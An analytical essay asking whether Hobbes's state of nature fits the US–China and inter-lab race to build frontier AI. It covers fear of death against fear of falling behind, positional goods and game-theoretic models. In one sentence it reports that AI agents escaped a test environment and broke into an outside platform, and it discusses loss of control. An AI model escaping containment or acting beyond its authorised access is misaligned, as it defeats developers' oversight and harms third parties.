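# Fear of violent death and fear of falling behind: does Hobbes's state of nature describe the frontier AI race?

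## Hobbes's state of nature and the race to build frontier AI

In political philosophy, the state of nature is the condition of people who live without a government. In the best-known account, *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that such people would live in a state of war, each with good reason to fear the others, until they set up an authority strong enough to protect them all. Many people who write about artificial intelligence now describe the competition to build the most capable AI systems in similar terms, with several rivals who distrust one another and nobody above them who can make them all slow down. "Frontier AI" means systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and a "lab" is a company that trains them.

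The comparison has an obvious weakness, which is that Hobbes's people fear their neighbours will kill them, while the companies and governments in the AI race mostly fear falling behind. Falling behind means having less capable AI than a rival, by some margin and for some time. How much this difference weakens the comparison depends on the role fear of death plays in Hobbes's argument and on what the loser of an AI race would lose.

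### Life without a common power

Hobbes describes the state of nature in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*. He begins by claiming that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others. Because they are roughly equal, they have similar hopes of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. Under a government, their quarrel would usually stop short of violence because there is a common power, an authority strong enough to make everyone keep the peace and their agreements. In the state of nature, there is no common power to protect people from one another.

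Hobbes finds three causes of quarrel in human nature. Competition leads people to attack others for gain, such as their land, cattle or labour. Diffidence, which in Hobbes's English means distrust, leads them to attack for safety. Glory, which is pleasure in one's own superiority and the wish to have others recognise it, leads them to fight over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

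Distrust is the cause of conflict that draws in people who would rather be left alone. Someone who has planted a field and built a house cannot be sure that his neighbours will leave them to him, and nobody will punish the neighbours if they don't. If he waits, they may join forces against him. According to Hobbes, the reasonable course is "anticipation", which means mastering as many other people as he can, by force or trickery, until he sees no power left that could endanger him. His neighbours can reason the same way about him. Hobbes adds that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, so even those who would gladly live "within modest bounds" cannot survive for long on defence alone and have to expand as well. Later writers on conflict call this pattern the Hobbesian trap. Each side fears an attack from the other, and that fear alone gives both a reason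 to strike first.

Hobbes defines war as the whole period in which people know that others are ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Two rivals can therefore be at war in his sense even if they have never fought. Because people are uncertain of keeping the proceeds of their work, nobody farms, builds, trades or studies, and they live in "continual fear, and danger of violent death".

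Hobbes did not think that the whole world had ever lived like this. His examples included parts of America, where he believed (wrongly, on most later accounts) that the inhabitants had almost no government, and the way people live once a civil war has broken out. He also pointed to kings, who have no common power above them and so stand "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. But he thought this kind of war much easier to bear, because each king protects the work of his own subjects while he guards against the others. This milder kind of war is the chapter's closest parallel to a contest between the United States and China.

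### Who is racing

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and the other between two superpowers. He puts the number of companies at around five, but allows that it may be as low as two or as high as a dozen. In late 2026 the American labs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". It puts the United States ahead in frontier models and in the use of advanced computing hardware, and credits China with a large supply of AI engineers and with cheap models.

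It is less clear that both governments have the same goal. Brookings' June 2026 podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI race* starts from the observation that the two countries differ in their strategies and goals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They worry that American talk of a race could cause one.

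Frontier systems now do work that until recently only experts could do. In the first days of September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model with large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Within a week, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported, the company announced that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It also said it had built an "automated research intern". Such a system matters to the race because it could enable recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, so a small lead might grow into a large one. Developers' control over these systems has not kept pace with the systems' abilities. Over the summer, some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a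 platform for sharing AI models.

### The analogy as its users state it

Few people who compare the race to a state of nature mention Hobbes. Croucher does, but his *Newsweek* article of November 2026, *The Internet Is Hobbes's Nightmare, Now With AI*, is about automated attacks on computer networks, where there are laws but "no common sheriff". *Thomas Hobbes vs Andy Clark on AI*, an invented debate between the two philosophers, is closer to the subject. Its Hobbes applies the term "state of nature" to any set of powers that check one another with no judge above them. Everyone else tends to describe the same conditions without naming Hobbes: there are rivals, there is no referee, and no rival can safely slow down by itself.

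All three of Hobbes's causes of quarrel, which are gain, glory and distrust, have a counterpart among the rivals. They have plenty to gain, since building AI has become enormously lucrative. Ferguson sees glory at work too, counting two or more "egomaniacs" among the chief executives, and the White House has made "global AI dominance" the aim of its national strategy. Distrust is the easiest of the three to document. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is what Hobbes called anticipation, because Bessent's conclusion depends on what he expects the other side to do and hardly at all on what he wants. Such expectations are hard to correct because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count planes or missiles, so each side has to guess how strong the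 other is.

The lack of an authority to enforce agreements is clearest between the United States and China. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an article from 20 September, the two governments had held no official talks on AI since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks. American officials hoped for at least one round on AI alone before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September, and wanted a joint working group with the authority to negotiate. After repeated delays, AI became one item in a meeting about trade. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported in the same week that each government saw the other as the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the necessary deal would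 fit on one page. The line Croucher quotes from *Leviathan*, "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", suggests Hobbes would have objected that such a deal also needs someone to enforce it.

The analogy is weaker between American labs than its users suppose, because these companies have a common power above them. *AI researchers don't understand the state*, a forum post from July 2026, complains that people in the field picture the future as a game between AI companies, with governments as "part of the scenery". The US government enforces the labs' contracts and protects their property, and no lab needs to post guards against an armed raid by a competitor. But the government has declined to set the pace of development. In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House told Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, and an order that Trump signed on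 2 June asks companies to voluntarily submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release. Ferguson calls this "a conscious decision not to regulate". The government could still intervene, whereas people in Hobbes's state of nature have no such authority to appeal to, and neither do Washington and Beijing in their dealings with each other.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had made enough progress on monitoring and alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios summed up the dilemma as the labs see it. If they slow down, they risk falling behind, and if they press on, they risk loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human intentions in ways people can no longer stop. So the labs' own people have begun asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain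 everyone at once. Their position resembles that of people in Hobbes's state of nature, who would all be better off at peace but cannot bring it about by disarming alone.

AI labs may be less helpless than they claim, and may be racing partly by choice. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work after the Hugging Face break-in, so a lab can slow down at least a little, for a while. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills on mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, which seems inconsistent with wanting an outside authority to enforce rules. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments have yet to require. Competition between countries also gives companies an argument against rules that could slow their own race. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, says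 that AI rules would help China gain superiority.

### The doubt about death

Even if the rivals are as distrustful as the analogy requires and nobody will restrain them, their fear still seems to differ from the fear of violent death that Hobbes describes. A person killed by a neighbour cannot try again. A lab that loses may go bankrupt or be bought by a richer company, and in either case its engineers will probably be working somewhere else within months. A state that loses its lead in a technology normally keeps its territory, its government and the chance to catch up. Some of these losses are very large, but on the face of it none is an existential stake, meaning a possible loss that permanently ends the loser's existence or independence.

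Those who call the stakes existential can reply that whoever first builds superintelligence could take over the world, as some writers hold. If so, a state that came second might lose its independence. Loss of control is a separate danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Extinction is certainly an existential danger, but it would kill the people at the leading lab as well as those at its rivals, so it gives nobody a particular reason to fear coming second.

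The disagreement runs together three questions that need separate answers:

- Are the stakes of falling behind existential?
- Do the rivals believe that they are?
- Does Hobbes's argument need them to be?

Whether the stakes are existential is a factual question. It depends on what happens to companies that fail and states that others overtake, and on whether an AI lead could become permanent. Past cases help answer this for companies and states, but much less for superintelligence, which has no precedent.

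A government that wrongly thinks it is racing for its life may behave exactly like one that is right. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they view certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. The argument doesn't require that view to be correct, but it does require governments to hold it sincerely, and public statements are poor evidence of sincerity when the speaker also wants a budget or an exemption from regulation.

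Chapter 13 of Leviathan gives mixed evidence on whether Hobbes's argument depends on the fear of death. He describes people quarrelling over cattle and smiles as well as over their lives, which suggests that rivals could fall into a state of war with much less than survival at stake. But when he turns to how people might escape that state, the first passion he names as inclining them to peace is the fear of death. Rivals who feared only falling behind might therefore have all of his reasons to fight without his main reason to stop.

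## Why the fear of violent death matters in Hobbes's argument

In Hobbes's argument, fear of death gives people a reason to attack their neighbours and also a reason to make peace. If the parties to some other conflict fear a smaller loss, the argument might hold for one of these and fail for the other. Hobbes sets out most of the steps in chapters 13 and 14 of *Leviathan*. He had explained several of them at greater length in the first chapter of *De Cive* (1642), a treatise on citizens and government.

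### The argument in eight steps

1. Anyone can kill anyone else, so strength alone makes nobody safe.
2. Death is the greatest evil, and people will do almost anything to avoid it.
3. Where there is no common power, each person has a right to do whatever he judges necessary to stay alive.
4. Nobody can be sure what his neighbours intend.
5. Striking first is therefore often the most reasonable way to stay safe.
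6. Since everyone can reason like this, everyone is in danger, and no victory ends the danger for good.
7. Fear of death, the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one by work all incline people to peace.
8. Peace lasts only under a common power, so people have good reason to set one up.

Hobbes's argument starts from an unusual definition of equality. He knows that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but in *De Cive* he counts people as equals if they can do equal things to one another. Killing is the greatest thing anyone can do to a person, so all who can kill are equals. Nearly everyone can, because the human body is "brittle", and its strength and wisdom perish with it. Hobbes thinks it would be a miracle if even the strongest lived to old age in the state of nature. At this stage of the argument, equality means only that each person is vulnerable to being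 killed by any other.

It is less obvious why death should be the greatest evil. Gorham, in *Hobbes and evil*, finds Hobbes's emphasis on death somewhat surprising. Hobbes agreed with the Epicureans that people are wholly material and do not survive their bodies, and the Epicureans concluded from this that death was nothing to fear. Gorham finds two reasons in *The Elements of Law*, which Hobbes finished in 1640: death takes away all our power, and losing it is the greatest of bodily pains. The claim about pain comes from Hobbes's physiology, in which pain is a slowing of the heart's motion, so the end of that motion must hurt most, though this is hard to believe of someone who dies asleep.

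The better reason to fear death is the loss of power. Hobbes defines a person's power as his present means of getting some future good, and he thinks of happiness as continual success in getting what one wants. Death ends both at once. This reason has little to do with bodies, so if a company or a government could permanently lose all its means of getting anything, then by Hobbes's reasoning that loss would be an evil of the same kind.

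In chapter 11 of *De Homine* (1658), Hobbes calls death the greatest of evils, but he also concedes that the pains of life can be so great that people count death among the goods if they see no early end to them. He hints at this in chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, where he says that people give up rights to secure their lives and the means of preserving life so "as not to be weary of it". Elsewhere, as Gorham notes, Hobbes presumes that anyone who kills himself is not of sound mind, which fits badly with the concession. The claim about death works best as a generalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* treats it as an assumption that people generally "shun death" and that most have a very strong desire to stay alive. That is enough for the argument, because people are no safer if a few of their neighbours are tired of life.

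Hobbes calls the permission to do anything necessary for survival the right of nature. In *De Cive*, he argues that people avoid death by a natural impulse, much as a stone falls, so it is not against reason for them to protect their lives. He adds that a right to stay alive would be worthless without a right to the means of doing so. Each person must also judge for himself which means he needs, because he and his neighbour are equals, and if the neighbour may judge for him, he may judge for the neighbour. Almost anything might turn out to be necessary, so in practice the right extends to everything, "even to one another's body".

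This right is limited only by sincerity. Hobbes says that someone who claims to need a thing for his survival without believing it may be breaking the laws of nature, but nobody in the state of nature has the authority to check. The right also places no duty on others. Everyone may take the same field, so a right to it is worth little more than no right at all.

### How fear leads to the first blow

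In *De Cive*, Hobbes defines fear as "a certain foresight of future evil", which includes distrust and taking precautions. He was answering critics who objected that people who were afraid of one another could not have borne to meet, let alone form a society. People who lock their doors at night are afraid in Hobbes's sense even if they feel no fright. In *Leviathan* he points out that people lock their doors, and even lock their chests against their own children and servants, in a country with laws and armed officers.

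This foresight leads to violence when people cannot tell what others intend. The moderate man in *De Cive* allows others as much as he claims for himself. He is willing to hurt people only to defend himself against neighbours who think themselves superior, but he may not know which neighbours those are. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that nobody can sign away the right to resist wounds, chains or imprisonment, because a man who sees others coming at him by force cannot tell whether they intend to kill him. People therefore fear death even from threats that may be much less than deadly.

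The worse the outcome people fear, the weaker the suspicion needed to start a fight. Suppose a farmer who waits runs a risk *p* of dying in his neighbour's attack. If he strikes first, he runs a risk *q* of dying in the attempt and also suffers other losses, *c*, such as wounds and a lost harvest. If *D* is how bad death is, striking first is better when *pD* is greater than *qD* + *c*, which means when *p* is greater than *q* + *c*/*D*. If *q* is 5% and death is a hundred times as bad as the other losses, the farmer should strike first if he puts the chance of a fatal attack above 6%. If the outcome he feared were only twice as bad as those losses, he should wait unless he put the chance above 55%.

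But however bad death is, striking first is never worthwhile if it makes dying more likely. Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, raised this difficulty when Warburton interviewed him for *The Best Thomas Hobbes Books*. He argued that if people cared above all about survival, fighting would often be unreasonable because it is dangerous. He accepts that the Hobbesian trap can make a pre-emptive attack rational, but he thinks the trap aggravates other causes of conflict, and that those causes explain much of the fighting.

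Winning a fight makes a man safe only for a short time. The man he has beaten may recover, and his other neighbours now have more reason to combine against him. Because the fighters are equals in Hobbes's sense, Hobbes concludes that victory cannot end the war.

### How the same fear leads to peace

Fear of death, hope and the desire for comfort give people a motive for peace. Reason then suggests terms they could agree on, which Hobbes calls laws of nature. The first is that everyone should seek peace as far as he has any hope of it, and otherwise use every advantage of war. The second is that a person should give up his right to all things if others will give up theirs, and keep only as much liberty as he would allow them. If they refuse, he has no reason to give up his, because he would "expose himself to prey".

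Of these passions, fear of death points most clearly towards peace. The desire for comfort also makes people compete for the same land, whereas all of them can have a lower risk of violent death at once. Oakeshott (2000), in *Hobbes on Civil Association*, traces peace to people's recognition that death is their "common enemy". In *De Cive*, Hobbes was confident that without fear people would pursue power over others much more greedily than society with them.

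Wanting peace is not enough to bring it about. When two people each promise to do something later, one of them has to act first, and the other may then break his word. Oakeshott explains that no reasonable person in the state of nature would take this risk, so such promises are unreliable until a common power can enforce them. Hobbes relies on fear here too, but it need not be fear of death. He writes that promises get their strength from fear of some bad consequence of breaking them. A heavy fine could be enough. Parties who did not fear for their lives could therefore keep an agreement if someone were able to punish them for breaking it. It is less clear that they would want such an authority badly enough to set it up.

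### Fear, vanity and belief

The political philosopher Leo Strauss gave the fear of violent death more weight than most readers of Hobbes do. In *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1936), he wrote that Hobbes based his politics on a moral judgement he had reached before he studied geometry and physics. According to this judgement, fear of violent death is the one passion that leads people to act rightly. Hobbes also judged vanity, the belief in one's own superiority, to be the most corrupting passion, and thought the state existed above all to restrain it. Strauss calls the fear "fundamentally just" and the vanity "fundamentally unjust". If he is right, people who competed for first place without fearing death would have the passion Hobbes thought most dangerous but lack the one that corrects it.

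Oakeshott admired Strauss's book but doubted its evidence that Hobbes held this view before he discovered Euclid, which was little more than the introduction to Hobbes's translation of Thucydides. In the later works, a morally neutral "striving for power" increasingly replaces vanity. Oakeshott thought Hobbes made the change deliberately, because he wanted a firmer basis for politics than a moral opinion. The objection leaves fear near the centre of the theory, but whether fear of death can hold a society together becomes a question of fact. It depends on whether enough people feel that fear strongly enough and fear nothing else more.

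Sharon Lloyd, a philosopher who studied under John Rawls, thinks that people often care about some things more than their own lives. On the standard reading of Hobbes, she told Marshall in *Decriminalising Hobbes*, a government can make people behave just by threatening to execute them. But Hobbes asked who would force the army to obey if an army was needed to force everybody else. Lloyd stresses what she calls transcendent interests, for which people are willing to die, and salvation is the chief example. Hobbes held that ambitious religious leaders had helped cause the English Civil War by misleading ordinary people about their religious duties, and no ruler can frighten people into obeying if they believe that obedience will bring eternal torment.

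Honour can be just as powerful. Lloyd retells Hobbes's story of a group of young women who were hanging themselves for some romantic idea. The suicides stopped when the elders decreed that they would strip and display the body of any woman who did so. Lloyd accepts that people in Hobbes's account naturally want to avoid violent death. But she argues that upbringing and belief regularly override this desire, so a government has to persuade and educate its subjects as well as punish them.

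Abizadeh (2011), in *Hobbes on the Causes of War*, gives survival a smaller part in starting wars. He argues that people fight mainly because they disagree and take disagreement as a sign of contempt. *De Cive* offers good support for this. Hobbes calls the combat of wits the fiercest kind, since refusing to agree with someone amounts to calling him a fool, and he adds that no enemies fight as bitterly as sects of the same religion or factions of the same state. But a few lines later he writes that the "most frequent" reason for wanting to hurt others is that many people want the same thing and can neither share nor divide it. Abizadeh answers that pride plays a part in these quarrels too, because someone who gives way admits to being less powerful.

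Abizadeh's later paper, *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War* (2020), traces how Hobbes's explanation of war changed. Abizadeh argues that by 1651 Hobbes had dropped the claim that war comes mainly from vainglorious people who seek to dominate others, but still held that people in general will fight over signs of contempt. The remedy Abizadeh finds in Hobbes still requires the fear of death, since one of the sovereign's tasks is to magnify that fear while neutralising glory. If this is right, people who did not fear for their lives could still easily go to war, but would find it harder to stop.

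Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton, the leading game-theoretic readers of Hobbes in the 1980s, asked whether sensible people would end up at war even without unusual pride or piety. A common model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two neighbours each choose whether to wait or to strike. Each would most like to strike while the other waits, then for both to wait, then for both to strike, and would least like to wait while the other strikes. Each does better by striking whatever the other does, so they fight, although both would have preferred peace. The result depends only on this ranking. Death makes the worst outcome very bad, but the loss of a market could produce the same dilemma if the parties ranked the outcomes the same way.

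In *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), Kavka argued that even moderates have to anticipate attacks, because they cannot reliably tell who else is moderate. In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), Hampton observed that neighbours who meet repeatedly can do well by cooperating, since each can punish a betrayal the next time. She attributed much of the conflict to people too short-sighted to see this.

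Mortal vulnerability affects Hampton's point, because a dead neighbour cannot retaliate. Rivals who are sure to survive the first blow can more credibly threaten later punishment, which gives parties who fear only falling behind one advantage over Hobbes's people. Scholars have not settled which explanation fits the text best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists short-sightedness, the prisoner's dilemma and irrational passion as possible explanations. Kavka, who applied Hobbes to nuclear deterrence, liked to tell Lloyd that her reading of Hobbes was probably the historically correct one, but that his own was more interesting because it applied better to current events.

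### A duellist, a martyr and a party too strong to kill

A duellist knows that he may die, but he thinks it worse to look like a coward. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that most duels come from rash words and the fear of dishonour. The duellist does not accept that death is the greatest evil, and he can't appeal to the right of nature, because he doesn't believe he has to fight to stay alive. A quarrel can therefore become deadly even when fear of death doesn't cause it. Threatening to hang the duellist may not deter him, but changing what counts as honourable might, as it did with the young women in Hobbes's story.

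Pride can also keep the peace. Oakeshott finds a rarer character in Hobbes, a man who overcomes fear by courage and is too proud to break his word. Hobbes saw an example in Sidney Godolphin, a poet who died fighting for the king in the Civil War. But Hobbes thought such pride was too rare to build his theory on, "especially in pursuers of wealth, command, and sensual pleasure", so he relied on fear, which he could count on finding in nearly everyone.

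A martyr fears damnation more than death, or hopes for something better than life. According to *Introduction to Hobbess Political Theory* (2019), Hobbes trusted that the fear of violent death could control people's dangerous hopes, while Thucydides thought that hope, above all the hope of immortality, tends to overwhelm even that fear. Roughly half of *Leviathan* is about religion, and in much of that half Hobbes tries to show from scripture that Christians can obey their ruler without endangering their souls. A martyr may still accept an argument for peace if it starts from what he already believes. Until he does, a violent martyr's neighbours have more reason to strike first, because they cannot deter him.

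The argument changes more if one party is too strong for anyone to kill. In *De Cive* Hobbes derives people's danger from their equality, so a party without equals is not in danger and does not need an agreement. He infers that "irresistible power" gives its holder a right to rule those who cannot resist. Even an ordinary conqueror may make the loser choose between death and a guarantee of future obedience, since it would be absurd to release a weak enemy and let him become strong. War can end this way even though only the weaker side is afraid. The peace that follows may be harsh. Gorham notes that Hobbes expects people to make peace only on equal terms, but a party with irresistible power does not need to offer them.

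If nobody can kill anybody, the parties are equal again, and some of the danger remains. Hobbes's farmer expects his neighbours to come for "his life or liberty" as well as his crops, and anticipation means mastering other people, which does not always require killing them. The eight steps then fare differently:

| Step in the argument | If nobody can kill anybody |
|---|---|
| Strength alone makes nobody safe | Fails if one party can grow strong enough to hold off all the others |
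| Death is the greatest evil | May still be true, but no rival can inflict it |
| Each may do whatever he judges necessary to stay alive | No longer justifies attacks on rivals |
| Nobody can be sure what others intend | Holds |
| Striking first is often reasonable | Holds if a rival could take something almost as important as life; otherwise requires much stronger suspicion |
| Everyone is in danger and no victory lasts | Holds for possessions and rank, unless a winner can subject the rest for good |
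| Fear of death, desire for comfort and hope incline people to peace | Only the desire for comfort and the hope remain |
| People have good reason to set up a common power | Depends on how much they expect to gain from peace |

People who could not die might still feel something close to the fear of death if the loser of a fight faced permanent enslavement, because that loss would be nearly as final. They would all have reason to fear it as long as none of them was sure of winning.

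## How the fear of falling behind differs from the fear of death

Hobbes pictures people who fear falling behind in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), where he compares life to a race with "no other goal, nor no other garland, but being foremost". He defines some two dozen passions by what a runner is doing and who is ahead of him. Looking at the runners behind is glory, and looking at those in front is humility. Trying to overtake the next man is emulation, but knocking him down is envy. A runner who hurts himself by hurrying feels shame. Being continually overtaken is misery, and continually overtaking the man in front is felicity, or happiness. Hobbes ends the list with "to forsake the course is to die".

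In Hobbes's race, the man in last place is miserable, but he is alive and may still catch up. Hobbes warns that the comparison "holdeth not in every point". None of his runners kills another, so it leaves out violent death, the danger that matters most in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*.

Rank matters so much in the race because Hobbes at the time defined power as relative. He reasoned that one man's power hinders the effects of another's, so power is "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. Two equally strong men pulling on opposite ends of a rope get nowhere, even if both double their strength.

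In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined power as a person's own means of getting what he wants, and no longer by comparison with a rival. Sandra Field (2014) argues that his concept of political power changed between the early and late works, so the older definition is not a safe guide to *Leviathan*. But Hobbes still discusses comparison in chapter 17, where he asks why people need a common power to live together when bees and ants do not. One of his answers is that man's "joy consisteth in comparing himself with other men".

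In chapter 11, Hobbes attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which he explains by insecurity rather than greed. Even someone who would be content with moderate power has to get more, because otherwise he cannot be sure of keeping what he has. A person can therefore end up in the race without caring about coming first. Kings, who have the most power, still make laws at home and wars abroad to secure it.

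### First place as a positional good

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for a good, such as first place, whose value depends on having more than others, so that not everyone can have it. He described a crowd in which anyone who stands on tiptoe sees better, until everybody does it. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), the Harvard Crimson's review of the book, gave the example of the latest dress from Paris, which is worth very little if everyone else is wearing one. Hobbes had made the same point about glory in *De Cive*, writing that "if all men have it, no man hath it". He concluded that no large or lasting society could begin from the love of it.

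Hirsch never clearly defined "positional good", and later writers have used the term differently. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as Old Master paintings, land by the sea and leadership jobs. People can want these for their own sake, whatever others have. Robert Frank's definition, the usual one in economics, covers goods that people value largely by comparing them with others of the same kind. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift focus on how much of a good a person has relative to others. Their main examples are means of competing, such as education and legal representation, which are worth less to anyone whose competitors have more.

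First place in the AI race is positional on all three definitions, but AI capability is only partly so. A model that designs a good drug will help patients just as much if a rival has a better model, whereas one that defends a computer network may be nearly useless if the attacker has a better one. In *Note Biografiche*, Hirsch's son Donald makes a similar point about knowledge. He thinks it can be "the ultimate positional good" where knowledge is power, but adds that people can now send any part of it that can be reduced to data around the world at no extra cost. How much a lab or a government has to fear from falling behind therefore depends on what it wants AI for.

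Contests for positional goods tend to waste effort. When more people compete for the same leadership jobs by staying longer in education, they spend more time and money, but the number of jobs stays the same. Tyssedal stresses that this can happen even if nobody cares about status, as long as many people want something in fixed supply. Economic growth once allowed most people to gain together, but Hirsch feared that as positional goods became more important, contests for them would "displace Smithian harmony by Hobbesian strife".

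### The two fears on five points

Hobbes uses "fear" broadly to mean foresight, so fear of violent death is the expectation that another party may end one's life. Fear of falling behind is the expectation that a rival will have more capable AI, by at least a certain margin and for at least a certain time. The size of this fear depends on both the margin and the time. A lab that expects to trail slightly for three months has much less to worry about than a government that expects to trail far behind permanently.

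| | Fear of violent death | Fear of falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| Is the loss absolute or relative? | Absolute | Relative to a rival |
| Can the loser recover? | No | Yes, unless the lead becomes permanent |
| Can everyone escape it at once? | Yes, under a common power | Only if the rivals stay close to level |
| Does any level of safety satisfy it? | Yes, though rivals may keep raising that level | Only if the party doesn't also want to be first |
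| Does it give rivals a common interest? | Yes, in peace | Yes, in a cheaper contest, but they still disagree about who leads |

A lab can fall behind while its own models are improving, if its rival's improve faster. A discovery that improves both labs' models equally doesn't change the gap between them. Progress that makes everyone richer or healthier doesn't give either lab less reason to fear the other's lead.

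Hobbes writes that vain men who rush into danger and then retreat would sooner lose honour than life, because an excuse can repair a damaged reputation but "no salve is sufficient" for death. Falling behind is usually closer to a loss of honour, in that it can be repaired. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes defines emulation as grief at seeing a competitor ahead, together with the hope of equalling or passing him later.

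The hope of recovery can make people more patient. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argues that states that would all prefer peace still arm against one another mainly because they fear exploitation, so a state that can survive a broken agreement or a surprise attack can wait to see what others do. But hope can also prolong a contest. Hobbes says that needy and hardy men want war to continue because they have no better hope "to mend an ill game" than "by causing a new shuffle". Likewise, a lab that is behind but expects to catch up may be the least interested in a truce.

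Two labs cannot both be first, but they can both avoid falling behind by a margin *m* if the gap between them stays smaller than *m*. The fear of falling behind is therefore easier to satisfy than the wish to win. Staying level can still be expensive. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain and Russia both built one, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent "a good deal of money" for nothing. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. Its author recommended building the railway and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build one.

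Hobbes allows his moderate man to stop mastering others once nobody is strong enough to endanger him, but the AI race has no such stopping point. Hobbes observes that people who reach the top in one kind of power take up another "as long as in any kind they think themselves behind any other". His examples are the Roman emperors Nero, who turned to music and poetry, and Commodus, who turned to fighting as a gladiator. Hirsch similarly concludes in his chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that no amount of economic growth can satisfy people's desire for distinction or for leadership positions.

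This contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the strength a person needs for safety depends on how strong his neighbours are. If they keep getting stronger, the moderate man has to keep up just to stay as safe as he was, and his precautions may then alarm them. Jervis points out that a householder who bars his windows worries only burglars, but a state that builds up its forces often makes other states less safe.

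People who fear violent death all want others to leave them in peace, while people who compete for first place want incompatible things. Competitors do share an interest in spending less, since the ranking would probably stay about the same if every lab spent half as much. But an agreement to keep the present ranking appeals most to whichever lab is in front.

The number of rivals also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that concern about relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with others, impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two. One reason is that two parties who cooperate can both gain on a third. By this reasoning, a wish to stay ahead should do more to prevent an agreement between Washington and Beijing than one among half a dozen labs.

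### Two runners and four finishes

Imagine two runners on a track with no steward. Each can trip the other before the finish, which is the equivalent of striking first. They can also make peace by agreeing to run fairly or to stop, but nobody will enforce the agreement. How far Hobbes's reasons apply depends on what happens at the line:

- The loser takes silver.
- The winner kills the loser.
- The loser must serve the winner for life.
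- Everyone dies, including the spectators, if either runner crosses the line carelessly.

If the loser of a two-man race still gets silver, a runner who would be content with silver has almost no reason to trip his rival. A runner who wants gold may do it for gain or glory, but he cannot claim the right of nature, because he doesn't need to win to stay alive. Distrust matters a little, since a runner who is tripped could lose his medal and graze his knee, but he needs strong evidence that his rival means to trip him before it makes sense to act first. Both runners would like a clean race, and if a steward arrived, the threat of a modest fine might be enough to secure one. Neither has much reason to call off the race, because then nobody gets a medal.

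If the winner of a race kills the loser, even a runner who would have been happy with silver has to win. Hobbes's reason for striking first then applies in full. So does his reason for seeking peace, because both runners will live if they stop together, though one who stops alone will die. Unlike Hobbes's war, however, the race ends. Hobbes's victor still faces other people who are just as able to kill him, while the winner of this race is safe. Both runners therefore have a selfish reason to make peace only if neither is certain to win. A runner who puts his chance at 90%, for example, could avoid a 10% risk of death by making peace.

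Hobbes's reasons for striking first and for seeking agreement both remain strong when the loser must serve for life instead of dying. Hobbes counts killing as only one way to deal with a competitor, since one may also "subdue, supplant, or repel" him. He says that fear of oppression leads people "to anticipate or to seek aid by society", meaning to strike first or join with others, because they have no other way to secure their lives and liberty. The winner may even prefer to keep the loser alive as a servant, because according to Hobbes revenge aims at making an enemy submit, and nobody can triumph over the dead.

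Servitude differs from death if the loser can hope to escape. A servant may run away or outlive his master, and someone who fears death above everything may surrender rather than fight to the end. But if the servant can never get free, the stakes are existential, because he loses his independence for good.

The race in which a careless finish kills everyone is the version closest to loss of control over AI. Neither runner can make himself safer just by running faster, and even one who is certain to win has a reason to want both to slow down. Hobbes's case for peace is therefore stronger here than when the winner kills the loser.

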